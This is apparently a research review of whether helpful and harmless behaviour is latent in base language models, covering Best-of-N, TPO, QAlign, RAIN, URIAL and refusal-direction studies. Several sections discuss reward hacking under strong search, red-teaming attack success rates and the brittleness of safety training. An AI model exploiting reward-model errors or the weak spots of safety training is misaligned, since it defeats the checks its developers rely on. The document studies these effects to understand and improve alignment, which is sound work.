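Ideal preference training would change the probabilities in the first column to those in the last. Sampling can achieve the same result without changing the model's weights, by drawing many answers and discarding most of them. If we keep every excellent answer, one in 55 of the decent ones and one in 403 of the poor ones, 72% of the remaining answers will be excellent. This takes about 72 draws for each answer kept.

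When a test-time method and a training method use the same starting model and reward, we should expect similar results. This would be true even if the reward had nothing to do with alignment, such as a reward for answers that rhyme. A match shows that the starting model and the reward are together enough to produce the behaviour, but not how much each contributed.

The comparison between TPO and DPO meets these conditions because both methods used the same SFT weights and the FsfairX reward model. The comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct doesn't, because Meta used its own preference data. The mathematics gives only a loose reason to expect similar results in that case, which is that different reward models learn from broadly similar human preferences.

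Real methods only approximate q. TPO has no KL penalty and returns the answer with the highest score. DPO has to fit one set of weights to every request, which makes the fit worse on any single request (Faria and Smith, 2025, *Sample, Don't Search*). That may be part of why TPO beat DPO. The KL penalty in RLHF may also matter less than the formula implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that an explicit KL penalty yields no more true reward than stopping training early.

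The equivalence also works from selection to training. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign* that RLHF has the same target as Best-of-N if the reward is the logarithm of an answer's percentile among the starting model's own answers. If β is 1/(N − 1) and there are no ties, the formula for q gives exactly the distribution of Best-of-N answers.

In *Agentic Monte Carlo*, Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to agents that shop online, run simulated science experiments and craft items in a Minecraft-style game. They left the agent's weights fixed and used the rewards from its earlier attempts to train a second network, which learned in advance to predict how much reward an unfinished attempt would earn. At test time, the method ran several attempts in parallel, copied the promising ones and dropped the rest. With more test-time compute, it overtook GRPO.

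The outcome also depends on how strongly the reward counts. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that gives a left-leaning answer to a political question 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values these answers at 1 and 2 points. With β at 1, applying these rewards lowers the left-leaning share to 77%. If the reward model exaggerates the user's preference and awards 0 and 3 points, the share falls to 31%. The starting weights are the same in both cases, so someone who looked only at the output could easily misjudge how neutral the model was to begin with.

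### Coverage

Tilting can't produce an answer that the starting model gives zero probability, whatever the reward. Actual language models give almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice the result depends on whether a good answer is likely enough to turn up.

The excellent answer in the example has a probability of 1%. It appears in 14% of batches of 15 samples, so even a perfect reward model couldn't select it more often than that at this batch size. It appears in 70% of batches of 120 samples, and Best-of-N would need about 127 samples to match the ideal trained model's 72%.

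Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure the starting model's coverage against a target model π* that gives good answers:

coverage coefficient = average of π*(y) / p(y), for answers y drawn from π*

If the target always gives the excellent answer, the coefficient is 1/0.01, or 100. If the starting model gave that answer half the time, the coefficient would be 2. So a higher coefficient means worse coverage.

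They then prove a limit that applies to every method that works by sampling answers and scoring them. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the starting model's answers. For any such method and any coefficient from 16 up to the largest possible, there are cases in which its average true reward falls short of the target's by at least

¼ × √(coefficient × ε²)

With a coverage coefficient of 100 and a reward model error ε of 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25, which is large if rewards run from 0 to 1. More computing power doesn't lower this minimum. The bound depends on the product of the coefficient and the error, so a more accurate reward model can partly make up for worse coverage, and vice versa. This makes it hard to divide the credit for a good result between the two.

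In these terms, revision beats plain sampling because it improves coverage. If TPO's instructions raise the probability of the excellent answer from 1% to 20%, the coverage coefficient falls from 100 to 5.

But this complicates the argument about pretraining, because TPO depends on the model's coverage when it follows detailed advice, and some of that coverage may come from supervised fine-tuning.

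### Twelve bits from a large network

The reward model influences TPO's answer only through its choices. Counted separately, these choices have 20 × 90 × 15 possible combinations, so they carry at most about 15 bits per request.

The real limit is lower, because each choice narrows the next. In the second round, the best of the ten answers must be the earlier winner or one of the five new ones, and the worst must be the earlier loser or a new one. This leaves 31 possible pairs instead of 90. For the same reason, only six answers can win at the end. The reward model therefore supplies less than 12 bits per request (20 × 31 × 6 = 3,720 combinations).

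These few bits limit how far the reward model can move the output. If each choice were made at random, with every possibility equally likely, all the choices would match the reward model's in about one run in 3,720. So if TPO gives a particular answer half the time, the random version must give it at least once in about 7,400 runs on average. In that sense the answer was already latent in the SFT model, at least with TPO's prompts. But picking it out of 7,400 runs would still require some way to judge answers.

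Most of the outside help comes from the judging. According to Faria and Smith, the Tülu 3 reward model, one of the two used with TPO, was trained on the same data as the 8B Tülu 3 DPO model, which used 271,000 preference pairs. If each judgement carries at most one bit, the judgements amount to at most about 34 kilobytes. The reward model's eight billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and it needs most of that to interpret the answers it scores. Its brief feedback therefore depends on a second language model that had its own pretraining.

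DPO gets similar feedback from the reward model, but only during training. The reward model's choices came to 4.3 bits for each of about 64,000 training requests, or roughly 277,000 bits in total. TPO passes this total after about 23,000 requests. A model trained with DPO then applies what it learned to new requests without further feedback, whereas TPO gets new feedback on every request and doesn't carry it over to the next.

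The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a choice matters. Choosing between a refusal and step-by-step instructions for a poison takes one bit. So the third premise is true if it means that the reward model provides little information per request, but that doesn't mean the reward model contributes little to harmlessness.

### When more searching makes answers worse

A reward model makes mistakes, and a longer search is more likely to find them. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but scores higher than any good answer. Best-of-15 returns such an answer 1.5% of the time, Best-of-1,000 63% of the time, and Best-of-8,192 almost always. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

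In Best-of-N, drawing more samples also means relying more on the reward model. Faria and Smith show that, under some strong assumptions, Best-of-N behaves like tilting with a β that shrinks as N grows, which gives the reward more weight. If rewards have a standard deviation of one point, their formula gives a β of about 0.64 for 15 samples and 0.32 for 1,024.

Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss from Best-of-N that has two terms. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/N, because more samples make it more likely that the batch includes a good answer. The second grows with √N × ε, because a larger batch includes more of the rare answers that the reward model misjudges. They also show that in some cases the loss does grow with √N, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

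They tested this with Phi-3-Mini, a small model from Microsoft, and four reward models, on school mathematics (GSM8K), the mathematics and chemistry parts of the knowledge test MMLU, and competition mathematics (MATH). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary answers. The first number in each cell is for Best-of-8,192 and the second for a more cautious method they designed.

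| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2B) | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3B) | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7B) | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

This is some of the clearest evidence of how much the reward model contributes. Every row uses the same Phi-3-Mini weights and search size, but the change from Best-of-N on MATH ranges from 3% to 42%. With the weakest reward model, choosing from 8,192 attempts at a school mathematics problem gives worse results than making a single attempt. The 3B reward model also beats the 7B one on two of the three tests, so a larger reward model isn't always better.

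The cautious method, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential multiplier with one that rises linearly with the reward. In the three-answer example, with β again at 0.5, the largest multiplier drops from about 72 (after dividing by Z) to about 7. This reduces the harm from favoring an overrated answer, but it also gives an excellent answer a smaller boost, so β needs tuning. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a given β, the method's quality never falls below a fixed level, however many samples it draws. Its measured advantage over Best-of-N is mostly modest and often within the margin of error.

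Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They show that for Best-of-N and similar methods, the true reward can change direction at most once as the search gets stronger. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which seems too strong because the true reward may rise throughout. The theorem is still useful because it shows that there is at most one peak, so if there is one, a developer with some true scores can find it.

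One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a reward model that was perfect except among its highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Best-of-N performed worse even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of answers. With about 50 or more samples, a softer rule that usually but not always picks the top-scoring answer achieved about 10% more true reward than Best-of-N, once its strength was tuned.

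The researchers also trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, in some runs with 25% noise in the labels. A larger reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. Each small model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When over-optimisation occurred, the true reward rose and then fell as Best-of-N drew more samples. If a reward model is wrong throughout, the best policy is to ignore it and use the starting model's ordinary answers.

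TPO doesn't seem to have reached this point. When Li and colleagues increased the number of answers from 15 to 120, scores that don't come from the reward model mostly kept rising, though XSTest fell by 0.8 points. Still, TPO searches harder than the number of answers suggests, because revision can reach answers that plain sampling would need thousands of attempts to find. The reward model may score some of those answers too highly.

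### QAlign and a fairer comparison with DPO

Faria and Smith designed a method, QAlign, that aims directly at the tilted distribution. Like power sampling, it keeps rewriting the end of an answer from a random position, but the reward model's scores help decide whether to keep each new version. QAlign accepts it with probability

min(1, e^((r_new − r_old)/β) × (old length / new length))

The model's probabilities cancel out of this formula because the model wrote the new ending. Over a long enough run, the versions are distributed according to q. More computing therefore brings QAlign closer to a fixed target, while Best-of-N's target changes as computing increases. QAlign then takes a majority vote among the final answers or, for open-ended tasks, picks the text that shares the most wording with the others.

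The main experiment used the 8B version of the Tülu 3 SFT model, a smaller relative of TPO's starting model, and the same Tülu 3 reward model that Li and colleagues used. It compared the results with the official DPO model, which was trained from the same SFT weights on the same preference data as the reward model. Every method generated 1,024 answers per question, and DPO's final answer was chosen by majority vote. This is a fairer test than TPO's main comparison, where the aligned models answered only once.

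| Model and method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| SFT, majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| SFT, vote weighted by reward | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| SFT, QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| DPO, majority vote | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.6 |

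(TruthfulQA asks misleading questions, MMLU-Redux tests knowledge, and IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions.)

QAlign on the SFT model and voting with the DPO model perform similarly, as the mathematics predicts. On GSM8K, MMLU-Redux and IFEval they are less than a point apart, with DPO slightly ahead. QAlign's higher average comes mostly from TruthfulQA, where it leads by 6.1 points.

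Majority voting, which uses no reward model, raises the SFT model's average to 62.3. Faria and Smith report that QAlign's average is 57% higher than that of a single answer, which puts a single answer at about 43. Voting alone accounts for roughly four-fifths of QAlign's gain. The reward model adds the last five points, but only if the method uses it carefully. Best-of-N uses the same reward model and averages almost nine points less than majority voting.

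A second experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained specifically for school mathematics, gave similar results. On GSM8K, Best-of-N outperformed QAlign at first, then got worse as it drew more samples. Faria and Smith also used GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in such problems and adds irrelevant details. The reward model was less reliable there, and the methods that relied on it got worse by more than plain voting did. QAlign matched plain voting only when given enough compute.

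These results are clearer evidence than TPO's that a good deal of ability is latent in the SFT model. But nearly all the questions have a single correct answer, so the model's attempts can agree on it. Majority voting doesn't work in quite the same way for deciding whether to help with a dangerous request, because if a model complies 70% of the time, the majority vote is to comply.

### When the model judges its own answers

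The simplest way to find out what the reward model adds to TPO would be to remove it and let the SFT model choose its own best and worst answers. No information about the particular request would then come from outside, so any improvement would have to come from the weights and the fixed prompts. Li and colleagues didn't run this test. Their simpler loop left out the rejected answer but still used the reward model to decide which answer to revise.

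Evidence from related methods isn't encouraging. *RefineBench* found that Llama models of three sizes got worse when they revised their own answers without guidance. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey research on written feedback and name circularity as the main problem with self-critique, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't notice that its answer gets the fact wrong. They cite studies in which self-correction failed when the critic shared the writer's blind spots, especially in smaller models. In another study they cite, a separately trained critic improved reasoning. They conclude that feedback quality is the main bottleneck.

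Self-critique sometimes works. The survey also describes Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, with substantial gains on a range of writing and reasoning tasks. Anthropic's Constitutional AI showed that a model can evaluate answers against a list of written principles. Perhaps a model can recognise a rude or incomplete answer more easily than a wrong step in a proof, because the fault is easier to see. If so, self-critique might do better on helpfulness and tone than the results on reasoning suggest. However, the models in such experiments have usually had post-training, so their skill as critics may come from that too.

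Adding more copies of the model doesn't solve the problem. Tayal and colleagues report that debates between models with the same biases tend to end in needless agreement, and that current debate methods don't consistently beat simpler approaches with one model. A calculation in Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, shows why. It covers judges that answer yes-or-no questions with normally distributed errors. If each judge is right 84% of the time, four together are right 98% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 90% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges can do better than 92%.

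The mistakes of a model and its own critic probably have a correlation much higher than 0.5. A reward model trained separately, on other people's judgements, makes different mistakes, and this may be much of what it contributes to TPO. Running the loop on the same requests with the reward model making the choices, then the SFT model, then a random number generator, would show how much of the contribution comes from this difference.

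## Harmlessness before safety training

TPO's starting model had already been trained to refuse, using more than a hundred thousand examples, so its good behaviour can't show what pretraining alone provides. We need base models for that. If harmlessness is latent in them, as mathematical ability seems to be, they should refuse some harmful requests without help and most with a little help.

### How often base models refuse

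Researchers commonly assumed that base models don't refuse at all. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues said so outright in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (June 2024). In September 2024, another team tested the assumption on Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and compared each with its chat version (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1).

Every model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark, and generated its answers by always choosing the most probable next token. An answer counted as a refusal if it started with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat versions 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

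The base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. If they had produced refusals at random, they would have refused both kinds equally often, so they must have been responding to something about the requests.

None of the prompts mentioned safety. The Qwen base model worked well with the markers that its chat version uses to separate speakers. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers adjusted its markers slightly. For LLaMA 1, they used plain labels for the two speakers and left out Vicuna's usual introduction, because it might have taught the base model how to behave. But all three prompts labeled the next speaker "assistant". In ordinary text, an assistant often declines a criminal request, so a refusal is a reasonable prediction. The same model would presumably predict a different response from a less scrupulous character.

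The scoring is also crude. It misses refusals in unusual wording and counts answers as refusals if they start with an apology, even when they go on to help. The researchers also warn that small changes to the prompt can alter a base model's output a lot. The 48% is good evidence that base models refuse fairly often, but the exact figure is uncertain.

### The refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group, at the same layer and position. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

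r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

They calculated *r* at many layers and positions and kept the one that affected refusal most while changing other behaviour little. This worked in 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding *r* to a chat model's activations usually makes it refuse harmless requests. With *r* added, Gemma 7B IT declined to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

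Arditi and colleagues then looked for the same direction in the base versions of four models. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Each base model's activations were much more similar to its chat version's *r* on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and the chat version's activations showed nearly the same pattern. They concluded that the direction exists before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning repurposes it for refusal.

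On its own, this shows only that a base model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which isn't surprising in a model trained on a lot of text about crime. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

The September 2024 team provided the missing evidence by adding the direction, *r*, to base models. They calculated *r* from 32 pairs of instructions. With *r* added, the base models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests, whether *r* came from the chat version or from the base model itself.

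The direction from the base model is more informative because the researchers obtained it from 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, without showing the model any refusals. These base models therefore had some connection between recognising harm and declining to help, and a small intervention was enough to activate it. Refusal, as a behaviour, was already latent in a fairly strong sense.

But adding the direction *r* didn't make the models better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which a harmless assistant has to do. It made refusal more likely in general, and the models also refused harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

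### Whether the refusals come from ChatGPT

Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so they may have picked up refusals from chatbot text in their pretraining data. Many of their refusals sound like a chatbot's. LLaMA 1 7B is a better test because all of its web training text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can learn to refuse without training on ChatGPT's output.

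LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. LLaMA 1 also tended to reply that it didn't understand or couldn't help, which the researchers call an "incompetent refusal". One of them suggested that people online often say they can't help because they don't know how. A model that predicts this reply to a harmful request will get credit for refusing, although the reply contains no objection to the harm.

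Evidence from the models' internals supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, refusal depended on the same direction before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism. In LLaMA 1, the base model's refusals didn't appear to depend on any single direction, so fine-tuning may have created a new mechanism. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the request, and its lower ability might explain the difference as well as the lack of chatbot text does.

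The researchers later tried Pythia 12B, a base model trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. It refused only 13% of the harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. They then added Vicuna's usual introduction, which describes a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Pythia now refused all of the harmful requests, although the introduction doesn't mention harm. This shows how strongly a base model's refusals depend on the character whose words it is continuing. It is weaker evidence that Pythia could recognise harm, because in many of these refusals it again claimed to be unable to help. Without a matching figure for harmless requests, we can't rule out that Pythia had become unable to help with anything.

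### Tests on newer base models

*SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three more base models on harmful requests from BeaverTails. Llama-3-8B refused 48% of them, Qwen-2.5-7B 35% and Mistral-7B-v0.1 16%. On HarmBench, a different set of requests, they gave harmful help in 48%, 33% and 42% of cases, respectively. Mistral's two figures come from different requests, but they suggest that many of its answers neither refuse nor help. A weak model can look harmless because it is incompetent, and this kind of harmlessness should shrink as models improve.

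Yu and colleagues also searched each model for a refusal circuit, a small set of neurons that can produce refusals by itself. The circuits contained less than 1% of the neurons in the searched layers. A model cut down to its circuit refused every harmful request in BeaverTails, and the full model's refusals depended on these neurons. They conclude that weak refusal circuits exist before any alignment training.

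That conclusion may be right, but the search supplied a lot of information by using example refusals to decide which neurons to keep. It chose 0.74% of about a million neurons in Llama-3-8B, and such a choice can carry roughly 66,000 bits, compared with about 12 per request from TPO's reward model. A network that refused every request would also score 100% on harmful ones. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, the circuits overlapped by only 26% on average, so there is no single refusal circuit.

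The Allen Institute's OLMo models allow a more direct test, because the institute releases versions from each stage of training. According to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026), an OLMo base model refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while the versions after SFT, DPO and later training each refused nearly all of them. In this family, most refusal behaviour appears during SFT, the stage that TPO's "unaligned" model had already completed.

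*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compares refusal directions in OLMo 3 before and after post-training. Across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining, the cosine similarity between the base model's direction and the final model's stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. That is about twice the similarity in a matched comparison with no real connection, but the directions are still more than 80 degrees apart. The paper concludes that post-training builds most of the refusal direction. This is a little surprising, since the OLMo 3 base model had already been trained on some of Tülu 3's assistant data.

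The apparent conflict between these results and those of Arditi and colleagues may come from a difference in measurement. Arditi and colleagues tested whether a base model's activations on harmful requests line up with the chat model's direction, while the OLMo 3 comparison tested whether two separately calculated directions are the same. Both results could be true if post-training builds a new direction that still draws on what the base model knows about harm. Consistent with this explanation, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a direction from a base model generally fails to steer its SFT and instruct versions, although earlier work had found that the instruct version's direction does steer the base model. Refusal may also involve more than one direction, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) argues.

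How often a base model refuses also depends on its developers' choices. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes models whose pretraining data included regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, the baseline model gave harmful completions 9.89% of the time, while two versions trained with reflections did so 2.92% and 1.01% of the time. Harmlessness in such a model does come from pretraining, but only because its developers included safety training at that stage.

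### Harmlessness from a prompt

URIAL, the fixed prompt with three sample answers, gives a better idea of how much harmlessness a base model will show if asked. These are some of Lin and colleagues' scores out of 5:

| Llama 2 model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base, plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| 7B base, plainly written examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| 7B base, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
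| 7B base, URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| 7B chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| 70B base, plain template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| 70B base, URIAL with one example | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| 70B base, URIAL with three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| 70B chat | 4.50 | 5.00 |

With the plain template, the 70B base model is clearly more helpful than the 7B one but no safer. Base models don't become more harmless by default as they improve, presumably because they also get better at helping with harmful requests.

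The prompt improves safety far more than helpfulness. For the 7B model, three examples add 2.7 points to safety and 1.2 to helpfulness. The 70B model scores 4.88 on safety with one example, which is about renewable energy and contains no refusal, so most of the improvement must have come from the general instructions to be safe and honest. The 70B base model could therefore already produce a responsible assistant's answer to a malicious request, and needed only a prompt indicating that the text was a conversation with such an assistant.

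Those 200 test requests were fixed in advance, so they don't show how well the prompt works against a persistent attacker. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports an experiment in which people tried to get harmful answers from models with up to 52 billion parameters. Models prompted with fourteen examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant were not discernibly harder to attack than plain models given a single example of dialogue. Having a separate model pick the least harmful of several answers (best-of-N) made the models much harder to attack. RLHF models also became harder to attack as their size increased. These are old models, and a modern base model may follow such a prompt more reliably. Still, the results suggest that a base model able to act as a harmless assistant can stop doing so under pressure, and that a separate judge helps prevent this.

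### Learning refusals without the requests

If a base model can already recognise which requests are harmful, it should need to learn only what a refusal looks like. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this with Response Tuning. They fine-tuned four base models on answers alone, so the models never saw which request an answer belonged to. This isn't test-time alignment, because training changes the weights, but leaving out the requests limits what the training can teach.

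The resulting models answered ordinary requests fairly well. A GPT-4 judge preferred the Llama-3.1-8B version's answers to those of a normally fine-tuned model 39% to 41% of the time, depending on the training data.

To test safety, An and colleagues mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary answers. Models trained on this mix refused far more harmful requests than models trained without refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on requests and refusals together, though they needed more examples. The models trained on the mix refused innocent requests that sounded alarming about as often as the normally trained models did, which means they had learned more than a general habit of refusing.

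Each refusal in the training data explained which safety policy the request had broken. These explanations reveal a good deal about the missing requests, so the models may have learned from the refusals themselves which topics to refuse. They still had to recognise those topics in new requests, and that ability probably came from pretraining.

An and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't change the weights. They took a URIAL prompt with four examples, one of them a refusal, removed the requests, and gave the remaining answers to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The scores, including the safety scores, were close to those with the full prompt. But all of these base models came out after ChatGPT, so the contamination objection applies to them too.

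### RAIN, or letting the base model judge itself

The reward model's part in TPO raised the question of whether a model could do the judging itself. For harmlessness, Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had already tried this with base models. (They are a different group from the one behind TPO.) RAIN stands for Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference, and it builds an answer a few tokens at a time:

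1. The model proposes several short continuations of the text so far.
2. The search follows one of them, favouring continuations that have scored well or that it has rarely tried.
3. The same model judges whether the answer so far is harmful. It gets the question twice, with the order of the options swapped, and the average gives a score between −1 (harmful) and +1 (harmless).
4. The search records the score, applies part of it to similar continuations, and rewinds to try again.
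5. After enough attempts, it keeps the continuation it visited most and moves on.

RAIN uses no reward model, no examples and no training. The researchers tested it on sensitive questions from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and GPT-4 judged the answers. They also had each model write 500 complete answers and choose the best one itself. The first three columns give the percentage of harmless answers, and the last shows how often the model judged harmfulness correctly.

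| Base model | One answer | Best of 500, self-chosen | RAIN | Correct self-judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 | 52 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 81.2 | 81.7 | 86.6 | 52 |
| LLaMA 30B | 82.2 | 88.1 | 97.0 | 81 |

LLaMA 7B gives a harmless answer nearly two-thirds of the time, so 500 attempts at a question will usually include plenty of harmless ones. But choosing among them did not improve its results, because it was barely better than chance at recognising which were harmless.

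LLaMA 30B could recognise which of its answers were harmless. This is probably the best evidence that harmlessness can be latent in a base model, since the contamination objection hardly applies to the first LLaMA models, and only the model itself evaluated its answers during generation. RAIN also gave the model only modest help, taking about four times as long as ordinary generation. For large models, it didn't reduce helpfulness. Ten human judges rated a LLaMA-2 13B model's answers 89.5% harmless without RAIN and 96.6% harmless with it, an improvement similar to the one GPT-4 found.

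RAIN also made models harder to attack. It cut the success rate of one automated attack on Vicuna 33B, a fine-tuned model, from 94% to 19%. The researchers don't claim that it would withstand an attacker who adapted to it.

The operator sets RAIN's goal in the question put to the model, so the search favors harmlessness only if the operator specifies it there. When Li, Wei and colleagues changed the goal to positive film reviews, the share of positive reviews from LLaMA 7B rose from 62.1% to 82.1%.

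### Who controls the prompt

A base model has learned to continue text written by people who refuse to do harm and by people who are willing to. URIAL and RAIN make it more likely to write like the people who refuse, but only when someone chooses to use them. This is a bigger problem for harmlessness than for helpfulness. People who run a model usually want useful answers, so they have good reason to use these methods. But harmlessness often protects others from the person making the request, who may prefer to leave the methods out.

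A prompt and a judge can still work as protection when a company runs the model on its own computers, because the company controls both and users can't remove them. The 2022 red-teaming results suggest, however, that the company shouldn't rely on the prompt alone. If the weights are public, whoever runs the model decides whether to include any such protection. Without it, Yu and colleagues' base models gave harmful help with a third to a half of the HarmBench requests.

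Post-training solves only part of this problem. Arditi and colleagues conclude from experiments that the safety training of open chat models is brittle. Safety training often acts mainly on the first words of an answer, and *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that even a strong tendency to open with a refusal doesn't ensure that the model refuses throughout the answer.

Even so, post-training makes a difference when a developer writes no safety instructions. Without them, Llama-2-70B-chat still refuses most malicious requests, while the base model scored 1.50 out of 5. A short prompt raised the base model's score to 4.88.

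## What post-training changes and what pretraining data had already set

If a short prompt can make a base model write like a responsible assistant, the base model and its chat version may not differ much. One way to check is to give both models the same text and compare which token each would write next.

### How often the two models agree

Lin and colleagues made this comparison in the work that led to URIAL, their prompt for base models. They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked where it ranked the chat model's next token.

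On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were in its top three. Lin and colleagues call the other 7.8% shifted. In one response, the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua", the answer to the user's question, and the breed's weight and length. The shifted tokens were mostly words that set a tone or organise an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", and words that begin a refusal or a warning, such as "sorry" and "cannot".

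Vicuna 7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two chat models that had SFT but no preference optimisation, gave similar results, with 5% to 7% of tokens shifted. SFT alone can therefore produce a shift of about this size, and TPO's starting model had presumably already undergone most of it.

The base and chat models' predictions also become more similar as an answer goes on. After about the first five tokens, the token the chat model outputs is on average among the base model's top five. Near the end of an answer, the base model may give that token a probability close to 1.

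### Why a few tokens can matter a lot

These percentages may understate how much post-training changes, because at every position the base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. After the words "Thank you for asking! The", few continuations make sense except an answer to the question. The 77.7% therefore measures how well a base model continues a good answer, which is easier than starting one.

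Small token probabilities also multiply over the length of an answer. If the base model ranks a token fourth, three others are at least as probable, so its probability is at most 1/4. Ten such tokens have a joint probability of at most (1/4)^10, which is less than one in a million. At Lin and colleagues' average rates, a 200-token answer has about 16 shifted tokens, which the base model ranks fourth or lower, and about 29 that it ranks second or third, each with a probability of at most 1/2. The base model would write that exact answer less than once in two billion billion attempts.

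That figure exaggerates the difference, because many other answers would be just as good. For example, a base model that never thanks the user may still name the Chihuahua. Coverage depends on the combined probability of all the good answers, which a count of shifted tokens doesn't measure. So a base model with 8% of its tokens shifted could give good answers often or almost never.

A single token can also turn help into a refusal or make a sum wrong.

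### A small model that supplies the missing words

A better test is to supply the missing words and see whether the base model can write the rest. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) let a large base model write until the probability of its top choice for the next token falls below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. A small chat model then adds one word, and the base model continues.

The method works because base models tend to give their most likely token a low probability at the points where their chat versions would write something else. In Fei and colleagues' comparison, the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the chat version's choice differed.

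In one test question, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team, 26 of them get called back, and the task is to find how many didn't make it. Llama-2-70B immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. When a 13B chat model supplied the words "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", Llama-2-70B worked through the problem and reached the correct answer, 17.

The table gives average scores (%) on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. The small chat models supplied about 10% of the tokens.

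| Model family | Large base model | Small chat model | Large base model with the small model's words | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The combination does much better than either model alone, and about as well as the large chat model. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and the small chat model 4.7%, but together they scored 86%. This is good evidence that the large base models already had much of the ability and mainly lacked the right words at the right moments.

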